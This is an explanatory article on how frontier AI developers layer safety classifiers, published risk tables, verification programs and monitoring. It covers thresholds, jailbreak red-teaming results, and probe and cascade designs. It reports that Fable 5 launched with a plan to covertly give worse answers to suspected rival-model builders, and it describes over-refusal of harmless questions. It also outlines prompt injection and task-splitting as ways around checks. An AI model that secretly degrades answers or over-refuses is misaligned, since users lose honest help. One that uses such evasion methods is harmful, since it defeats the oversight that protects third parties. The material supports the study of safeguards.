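# Layered safety classifiers and static risk tables in deployed frontier models

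## What safety classifiers and risk tables are

AI companies use safety classifiers and static risk tables to limit what people can do with a released model. A static risk table is a list, fixed before release, that sorts uses or actions into risk categories and assigns a response to each, such as allowing or blocking. A safety classifier is an automated system that checks whether a request, model output or action falls in a restricted category.

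Claude Fable 5, a large language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, works with both. Suppose a security consultant finds a flaw in a client's web server and asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A classifier running alongside the model flags the request as offensive cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model with its own safeguards, answers instead of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the consultant sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

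The table behind this exchange is public. In it, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Exploit development is in the second, "high-risk dual use", which the company expects to block. Repairing an already identified flaw counts as benign, so Fable 5 would normally have written a patch if the consultant had asked for one.

The people who write the table decide in advance which kinds of work carry too much risk. The classifier must identify, from a single request, which kind of work is involved. Either part can fail on its own. If a company lists a harmless activity as restricted, even a perfect classifier will block it. If the classifier mistakes a request for malware for ordinary programming, the request will get through however well the table is written.

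"Static risk table" is a descriptive label for what AI laboratories call policies, categories or taxonomies. Anthropic has "categories" of cybersecurity use and a general Usage Policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses "policies" and "taxonomies" in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). "Static" means fixed between revisions. The table does not change during a conversation, but the company can replace it at any time, and sometimes does so quickly. Fable 5 launched with a plan to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be building rival language models. Researchers protested, and the next evening Anthropic kept the category but announced that it would openly hand such requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

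### Why developers do not rely on refusals alone

Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests. After the model has learned from a large body of text, they show it examples of good refusals and reward the answers that people, or other AI systems applying written principles, rate higher. They add separate classifiers because this training doesn't work in every case.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only a few dozen, can undo it. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the request is reworded. Developers can patch each weakness as they find it, but a model patched often enough may start to refuse legitimate medical questions, a fault known as over-refusal.

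A classifier leaves the capabilities in place too, but it is outside the model, so the company can adjust or remove it separately. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic supplied it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic reports in the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5, whose classifiers switched such work to Opus 4.8, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. In another set of launch tests, the classifiers blocked requests outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tasks. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise undisguised cyber work but little evidence of how well they would stop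 a determined attacker. An attacker who got past them would have access to the abilities of Mythos 5, with only the model's own training as a remaining safeguard.

Developers therefore combine several layers of safeguards, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls "defense in depth". The usual layers are refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring after the fact. Refusal training works inside the model. Classifiers check the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. Access controls determine who may use which version of a model, as with the vetted users of Mythos 5. Monitoring after the fact means searching past conversations for misuse that the live checks missed, and Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days for this purpose. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data, though biology that could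 help someone modify a pathogen also helps in developing vaccines.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar stack of model alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to a closed computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The company uses a comparable mixture against distillation, or training one model on another's output, which can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the drop cannot be credited to the classifiers or to any other single layer.

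Monitoring after the fact is the layer least visible to users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of it at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a human should look. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. These figures measure agreement with another automated system, so they don't include harm that both missed. The assessment comes too late to stop the response it follows, but it helps expose patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that since June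 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Errors, thresholds and disguised requests

A classifier may be a language model instructed to look for harmful content, a smaller model trained for the task, or a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity. Many produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. With a threshold of 0.6, a request that scores 0.7 is flagged and one that scores 0.5 goes through.

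A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags, such as a student's homework question that sets off a weapons filter. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that it lets through, such as a request for ransomware that scores as low as routine office programming. Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Neither rate is the share of flags that are mistaken. In an invented example, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags are mistaken. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable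 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure differs from all three rates because it counts sessions with any flag, correct or mistaken, and a session can contain many requests.

Whether a flag is a mistake can depend on whether it is judged against harm or against the risk table. The day after Fable 5 came out, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a lesser model. (By the time his article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.) Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and did not want to hold back the model for everyone else. The question was harmless, so the flag was a false positive in that sense, and Anthropic counts such cases that way. But the classifier had done roughly what its makers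 wanted under the table then in force, so fixing the problem would have taken a narrower table rather than a better classifier.

Biology and cybersecurity are difficult to gate because much of the work in them is dual use, meaning it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. A scan of a program for security holes helps both the engineer who wants to close them and the thief who wants to get in, and the two may send exactly the same request. They differ in who they are and what authorisation they have, as Anthropic writes of its high-risk category, but a classifier often cannot determine either from the text. The company must then block both people or allow both, unless it has another way to find out who they are. This is one reason the layers include access controls.

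Some users also disguise what they want. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user whose plain request for malware is refused might get the code by using an unusual prompt. Jailbreaks can defeat the model's training, the classifiers or both. When a jailbreak defeats a classifier, it produces a false negative that the user caused deliberately. The miss rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often this will happen, because people who send ordinary traffic are not searching for the classifier's weak points.

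### Conversations and actions

A developer can apply these checks to the content of a conversation or to the actions of an agent, a model that uses tools, for example to run commands or edit files. In a conversation, the danger is that a person could use the model's information or code to cause harm, so the classifier has to recognise the subject and, as far as possible, the purpose. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for their users, can do damage directly.

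The danger of a command is much harder to judge from its wording than the danger of a question. The same instruction to delete a folder is routine on a programmer's own laptop but disastrous on the server that holds a company's customer records. A check on actions therefore has to account for where the command will run, what it will change and whether the user asked for it.

Checks on content mainly guard against the user, while checks on actions often protect the user from an agent's mistakes or from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, a web page might tell any visiting agent to send its owner's files elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum cites Meta's AlignmentCheck tool, which checks an agent's written reasoning for signs that an injection has diverted it from the user's request. Other protections don't use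 a classifier, such as sandboxes, which keep the agent inside a closed environment, and permissions, which limit the systems it can reach.

Both kinds of gating can operate in the same product. Fable 5's content classifiers also run in Claude Code, where they review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Other people may also need protection from an agent's user. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation on its own. A content check could have examined the attackers' instructions, and an action check could have examined the attempted break-ins.

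### From moderation filters to frontier models

These classifiers developed from the content moderation filters that online platforms used to find hate speech, threats and sexual material. AI developers built similar filters for the text that language models receive and produce. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are families of models trained to sort text by type of harm, and businesses that install Llama Guard can change the list of types. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, employees review some of the content that automated filters flag.

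In 2025 Anthropic applied the technique to a narrower and more serious problem, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules describing permitted and restricted content. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), Anthropic argued that its safeguards met its own standard for models that might assist with such weapons. A later version of the classifiers runs as a cascade, with a lightweight first check on all traffic and a stronger classifier for suspicious exchanges. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing requirements, which is low enough to make screening every conversation practical.

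The restricted areas grew much wider in 2026. For some time, Anthropic had blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, and Anthropic soon added the development of frontier language models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have classifiers for the same areas. OpenAI's models have safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and distillation.

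Broader classifier categories affect more people with ordinary reasons for asking. A filter for weapons questions rarely affects a working biologist, but one that covers virology, toxicology and drug design affects her daily work. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, and on its help page it still advises against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.

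## The risk table and its categories

In early July 2026, when Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, it published the four categories that the model's cybersecurity classifiers use. It also listed some activities that overlap with cybersecurity but fall outside the classifiers' scope. The table below gives each category's criterion, a few examples and Anthropic's intended response at the time.

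| Category | Criterion | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or contributes to very severe harm | Ransomware; denial-of-service attacks; sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Could do great harm but is also everyday work for security professionals; context separates good use from bad | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
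| Low-risk dual use | Tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Core defensive or IT work with little or no chance of abuse | Debugging; installing patches; reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |
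| Out of scope | Overlaps with cybersecurity but lies outside these classifiers' remit | Fraud without malware; cheating in games; theft from cryptocurrency wallets | None from the cyber classifiers; separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful |

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weak points. Reverse engineering malware means taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fable 5 may monitor a prompt instead of simply allowing or blocking it.

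### Why the categories differ

Anthropic regards all security skills as dual use, so it considers whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given skill rather than blocking everything that attackers find useful.

The prohibited category includes ransomware, which benefits criminals far more than defenders. It also includes some techniques that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits these anyway because they can do great harm and appear often in real attacks.

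High-risk dual use covers work in which professionals deliberately imitate criminals. A penetration tester, for example, gets in by an unexpected route, acquires privileges she shouldn't have and moves from one machine to the next. Whether such work is acceptable depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed to it, so asking whether attackers or defenders gain more doesn't settle the case. Anthropic also puts security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems in this category.

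Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block both prohibited and high-risk requests, so the distinction made no practical difference to most users, but it mattered for exemptions. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a simpler scheme for those models, with only these two categories, both blocked by default. Defenders could apply to have the blocks on high-risk work lifted, but the blocks on prohibited work stayed in place even for those Anthropic approved.

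Defenders gain more than attackers from the activities in the low-risk and benign categories. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic notes that the US government takes the same view. Anthropic still blocks a large share of low-risk requests, as a safety margin against high-risk ones that look similar.

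Small differences between requests can put them in very different categories of the risk table. Anthropic prohibits help with writing or debugging malware but classes taking malware apart as benign. It also prohibits phishing messages that deliver malware but treats scam messages without malware as out of scope, so the classifier has to detect malware delivery as well as deception.

### The same request from different people

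Context is the hardest thing to put in a fixed list. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a request that Claude Code blocked with a message stating that it appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. Helton registered for the company's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted security professionals, and Anthropic approved him for dual-use work within days. The kind of work had not changed, but Anthropic now knew who was asking. The error message was also misleading for people in this position, since a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

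The difficulty extends to work that Anthropic considers benign. In spring 2026, before Fable 5 came out, Claude Code refused a request from the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) to explain how a worm, or self-spreading malware, stole login tokens, although the worm targeted Claude Code itself. In July, Anthropic put malware reverse engineering in the benign category for Fable 5. Yet according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the classifiers on its generally available models might still interrupt malware analysis, probably because a question about how a worm steals login tokens reads much the same whether the person asking wants to stop the worm or copy it.

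A company could add the user's intention to the table. *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) describes a Scale AI scheme that plots intent, from benevolent to hostile, against the seriousness of what the system is responsible for. A later version adds how independently the model acts. The paper's example of disguised hostility is a request for a grandmother's secret recipe, where the recipe is for napalm. The subject reveals the hostile intent there, but nothing in a request for a penetration test would, so the developer would have to rely on the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can invent.

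Anthropic gathers the missing information outside the conversation. In July it said it would block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it had better controls. By October it had divided its verification program into three tiers, for defensive work, authorised penetration testing and critical infrastructure testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that the new Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing and exploit generation, and that organisations needing such help could apply for access to Mythos.

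For vetted users, the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent, among other things, in every tier. Most of these are effects or intentions, whereas July's list prohibited mostly techniques. The middle tier now allows developing offensive tools and imitating real attackers, which several of the July prohibitions would probably have covered. Anthropic seems to have less need to ban a technique outright once it knows who is asking.

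Verification can establish who a tester is, but Anthropic relies on a company's in-house team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A classifier that later reads the tester's request cannot check this approval. Verification also gives AI companies influence over who can defend themselves well. OpenAI runs its own trusted-access program, and according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), such programs let the companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

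### A category that depends on other models

Anthropic classes vulnerability finding as low-risk dual use if other widely available models can find the flaw. If they cannot easily find it, Anthropic calls the work "high-uplift" vulnerability finding and classes it as high-risk. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model's help.

Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that many other models can find does little to hinder attackers, and it deprives the software's owner of a chance to fix the flaw. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, however, an attacker who got past the safeguards would gain something unavailable elsewhere.

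The boundary therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as serious if the jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects it. Similarly, a search that counts as high-risk under the table of uses this year may count as low-risk next year, even if Anthropic doesn't change the table's wording.

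Recent tests give some idea of how much the restricted category contains. Anthropic says that an unnamed security firm checked the confirmed bugs that Mythos had found, and that one in six had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. If those other models are widely available, about five-sixths of these bugs would be low-risk under the July criterion. The figure is second-hand, comes from one firm, and depends on which models the firm chose.

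Such an advantage can also disappear quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results from a test in which models try to rediscover published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, found 78.3% of them. Opus 5.5, released later that month, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. In November, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. To apply the July criterion precisely, Anthropic would have to track such changes across the industry.

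The criterion is also hard to apply to a live request. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to check her code for security holes doesn't know how well hidden they are, so a classifier can't tell from her request. That becomes clear only when the model finds a hole, and the classifier would then have to estimate whether other models could have found it too.

In September, Anthropic set a simpler rule. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, as Opus 5 already could. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually ship software, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A classifier can normally distinguish source code from binaries. The distinction may also serve as a rough substitute for context, since a company's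 programmers have their product's source code while outsiders often have only the binary. It works less well for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect the new cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than the previous ones on Fable 5. It presented the change as a reduction in false positives, but acknowledged that part of it came from allowing vulnerability discovery. Some of the blocks that disappeared had been correct under the July table, so the figure reflects a more permissive rule as well as any improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

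### Harms outside the list and harms in pieces

Anthropic leaves some harmful activities off the cyber list. Its out-of-scope examples range from game cheating to wallet theft. It says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it does not consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which are which. Readers therefore can't tell from the list whether any classifier would block a request for help with wallet theft. The Usage Policy still applies, so a request that passes the cyber classifiers may break Anthropic's rules.

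A narrow scope gives the classifier much less to learn, and its developers fewer borderline cases to settle, than if it had to recognise scams, game cheats and malware. But even a perfect cyber classifier protects only against the harms it covers, so the rest go unchecked unless another safeguard deals with them.

A more serious problem is that the table sorts single uses, so someone can divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. Suppose an intruder asks, on separate days, which services a company exposes to the internet, how a historical vulnerability worked, and how to administer a certain type of server. Anthropic would class the first question as low-risk dual use and the other two as benign. Each answer might be reasonable by itself, but together they could help the intruder prepare a break-in.

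Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, so it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. An attacker who has collected the harmless pieces must still write the exploit or get it elsewhere. This hinders many cyberattacks, but not those that need no new exploit, such as one that uses a stolen password.

Another answer is to monitor usage across multiple requests for patterns of misuse, as the safeguards on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, according to Help Net Security. This should make it easier to connect the steps when they all come from one account. It would help less if several people shared the work, or if they took some of their questions to another company's model.

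Anthropic responded by restricting much more in biology. Digital Today reported the company's concern that well-funded groups could use the new model more effectively than earlier models for high-risk research while asking only seemingly benign questions. A list of obviously dangerous topics would miss such research. Blocking almost all biology, as Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch, addresses this problem but also restricts nearly everyone else who asks about the subject.

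Beneficial projects can also contain steps that look dangerous. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic points out that researchers isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A classifier that judges one step at a time can therefore allow a harmful project and block a beneficial one.

### Lists for biology and from other developers

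Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August to describe permitted uses in more detail. In its own testing, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and it gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual use, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still trigger a fallback.

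The restricted part of the biology list consists largely of fields of research, whereas the cyber list separates activities within one field. A programmer can get help patching a flaw even though Anthropic blocks help with exploiting it. But a virologist's request falls in a restricted field whether she is studying how a vaccine works or how a virus spreads. The lists may differ partly because defensive and offensive work in biology often involve the same experiment.

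Developers of general moderation filters such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard have to list what is harmful. For the cyber table, Anthropic has to grade activities that are useful most of the time, so it needs a criterion for weighing attackers against defenders. It also sets one table for all Fable 5 users, so a hospital and a security firm start with the same restrictions.

### The case for a fixed list

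A company could have an AI system estimate the risk of each request instead of using fixed categories. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose something similar for businesses that use AI. They argue that risk tiers assigned before deployment cannot capture later changes in how an AI system behaves, so their design would continually recalculate risk scores. They leave testing it in practice to future work.

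A fixed list makes it easier to treat users consistently. Developers need to settle what is in scope before they can train a classifier to recognise it quickly and reliably. If they succeed, two people who make the same request get the same response. A fixed rule is also harder to evade by lying. When a company blocks exploit development for everyone it has not verified, an attacker gains nothing by claiming to be a penetration tester, whereas a convincing lie might work on a system that weighed the user's explanation.

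Publishing the list lets outsiders challenge it. A security professional might object that defence evasion belongs with the high-risk activities, since testers need it for authorised work. Anthropic invites such criticism and says it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them.

Outside researchers can also use a published list to check the classifiers by writing test requests for each category and counting how often the response differs from the intended one. Without a list, they could record that Fable 5 blocked a request for help with a firewall, but they could not tell whether this was an error by Anthropic's own standard.

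Such an audit would work better for some categories than for others. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited requests, so every one that gets through is a miss. For low-risk dual use, it says only that it expects to allow many requests and block a large fraction, which almost any result would fit. To test high-uplift vulnerability finding, an auditor would first have to establish what other models could find on the day of the test.

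Publishing the list helps attackers, but probably only a little, because the categories are broad and anyone can learn roughly where the limits are by trying a few requests.

A company can revise a fixed list and keep most of these advantages if it announces each change. Anthropic published its July categories and then announced the September revision, so outsiders could see that some of the later drop in blocks came from the rule change. If the rules had changed continuously, an auditor examining a block from July might no longer be able to tell which rule caused it.

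## How the classifiers are trained and run in stages

A risk table is written for people and describes kinds of work, such as exploit development or virology, but a classifier receives only text. A developer can apply the table by giving a language model the written rules and asking whether a request breaks them (a "prompted" classifier), or by training a model on many examples labeled harmful or harmless.

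Anthropic tried prompted classifiers first and then switched to trained ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model trained for this one task costs much less to run, and that the developer can train it further to correct weaknesses testers find.

### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with the constitution, which lists harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless categories, a classifier might learn to flag any mention of chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that including them was essential for limiting over-refusal.

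A language model then writes the examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful ones. The model writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. For example, it might use the rule on high-school chemistry to write a pupil's question about why salt melts ice, with an answer that the classifier should allow. A prompted model then removes any refusals.

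Anthropic can produce many examples this way, and new ones whenever it changes the rules. But a mistake in the rules carries over into the training data, and producing more examples won't correct it.

Real users also write less tidily than a language model following instructions, so Anthropic makes varied copies of each example by translating it, rewording it or putting it in the form of a known jailbreak, without changing its meaning. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which it collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

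### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that read the user's prompt and one that read the model's answer without the prompt. Answers were harder to check because chat products display them as the model writes them, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A classifier that waited for the full answer would either delay every answer or let the user read a harmful one before it was checked. Anthropic's output classifier instead gave a new score after every token, and the system stopped the answer as soon as a score passed the threshold.

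Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. In training, the classifier makes this estimate at every position in an example. Training compares each estimate with the label of the whole text and reduces the sum of the errors, plus a small term for ordinary next-word prediction that keeps the model stable.

The start of an answer is hard to classify because the same sentence about controlling the temperature of a reaction could open a school lesson or a weapons recipe. The label covers the whole text, so training pushes the classifier to treat that harmless sentence as dangerous in one example and safe in the other.

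Sharma and colleagues tried using the highest score so far as the estimate, instead of the latest score. This matches live use, where one high score ends the answer. It improved performance but made training less stable, because training corrected only the highest-scoring position. They suggested starting with the latest score and moving gradually to the highest.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's,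 the best attempt got answers to six.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the classifier had flagged the answers correctly. A programming error in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a second set of classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The new classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

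The paper's two main results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype. The later version had the tolerable refusal rate, but its robustness figures come from automated tests.

### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Testers found jailbreaks in which the prompt looked harmless to the input classifier and the answer looked harmless to the output classifier. An answer such as "Yes, but let it cool first" could be advice about bread or about something dangerous, and only the question shows which.

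Such jailbreaks often make the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the attacks worried them because it suggested that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy less.

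Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It scores the prompt before the model replies, then scores the reply as it grows, a small batch of tokens at a time. Anthropic needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. But that classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguards now take about 50% more compute to run.

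Red-teamers then attacked both designs, trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own account. One attack on the exchange classifier also drew answers to all eight, after 100 hours.

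### What a cascade costs

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a developer can save money by giving all of them a cheap check and only the suspicious ones an expensive check. If the cheap check costs c1 per exchange, the expensive one costs c2, and the cheap check passes on a share q of the traffic, then:

average cost = c1 + q × c2

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 20, and 5% of exchanges go on to the second check. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, a tenth of what running the second check on every exchange would use. If the first check finds 60% of exchanges suspicious, the average rises to 13 units. Above 95%, the cascade uses more compute than the second check alone, because nearly every exchange goes through both.

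When the lightweight first classifier flags an exchange, the system sends it to a more compute-intensive classifier for closer examination rather than refusing it. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for flagging and accept many false positives at the first stage. A miss is more serious because the second classifier never examines that exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a cascade of two language models. The first checked all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the second, which they had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first used about a third as much compute per check as the second. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first check accounts for 77% of that, which is the share they report.

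The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from upgrading the more compute-intensive classifier. Its newer version ran on more efficient software and used three times less compute even without the cascade. To save much more, Anthropic had to find a way to check everything with less compute.

### A probe inside the model

A language model does a large amount of arithmetic on each token, in a series of steps called layers. The intermediate results are its activations, and they carry information about what the text means. A linear probe is a small formula that turns these activations into a score. It multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

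z = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + b

Here a1, a2 and so on are the activations, and training sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b. The score z is a logit, so zero means even odds of harm, a positive score means harm is more likely than not, and a negative score means it is less likely than not.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the main model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

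During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that it responds to sustained evidence and one alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer. In live use, Anthropic replaces this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

Anthropic also changed how errors are weighted in training, to handle harmful answers that open harmlessly. Each position's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score at that position, so the positions that look most harmful dominate. Suppose a harmful answer scores −4 and −3 in its harmless opening and +3 once the dangerous part begins. The last position then gets about 99.7% of the weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, even though the whole example is labelled "harmful". In a harmless example,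 the same weighting heavily penalises any high-scoring position, which is useful because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

The developers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose attacks they had not used in training. When the probe used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the low-compute language model from the earlier cascade and almost as low as with the Haiku 4.5 classifier. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it is better suited to choosing exchanges for a closer check than to refusing them by itself.

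The probe also made different mistakes from the language models. On the red-teaming data, its scores agreed less with those of the external classifier (the separate Haiku 4.5 model) than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. When two checks make different mistakes, one can often correct the other. Averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of external classifiers did. The developers chose the best mix of the two scores using the same data they measured it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a plain average did nearly as well.

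### The system in production

The final design, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts these parts together. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, the external classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the external classifier gives it −3. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25, and if the threshold is zero, the answer continues. If the probe's score had been 6, the final score would have been 1.95 and the system would have stopped the answer. The external classifier can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score but not a very high one.

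Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 50 in every 100,000 exchanges. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is not a false positive rate.

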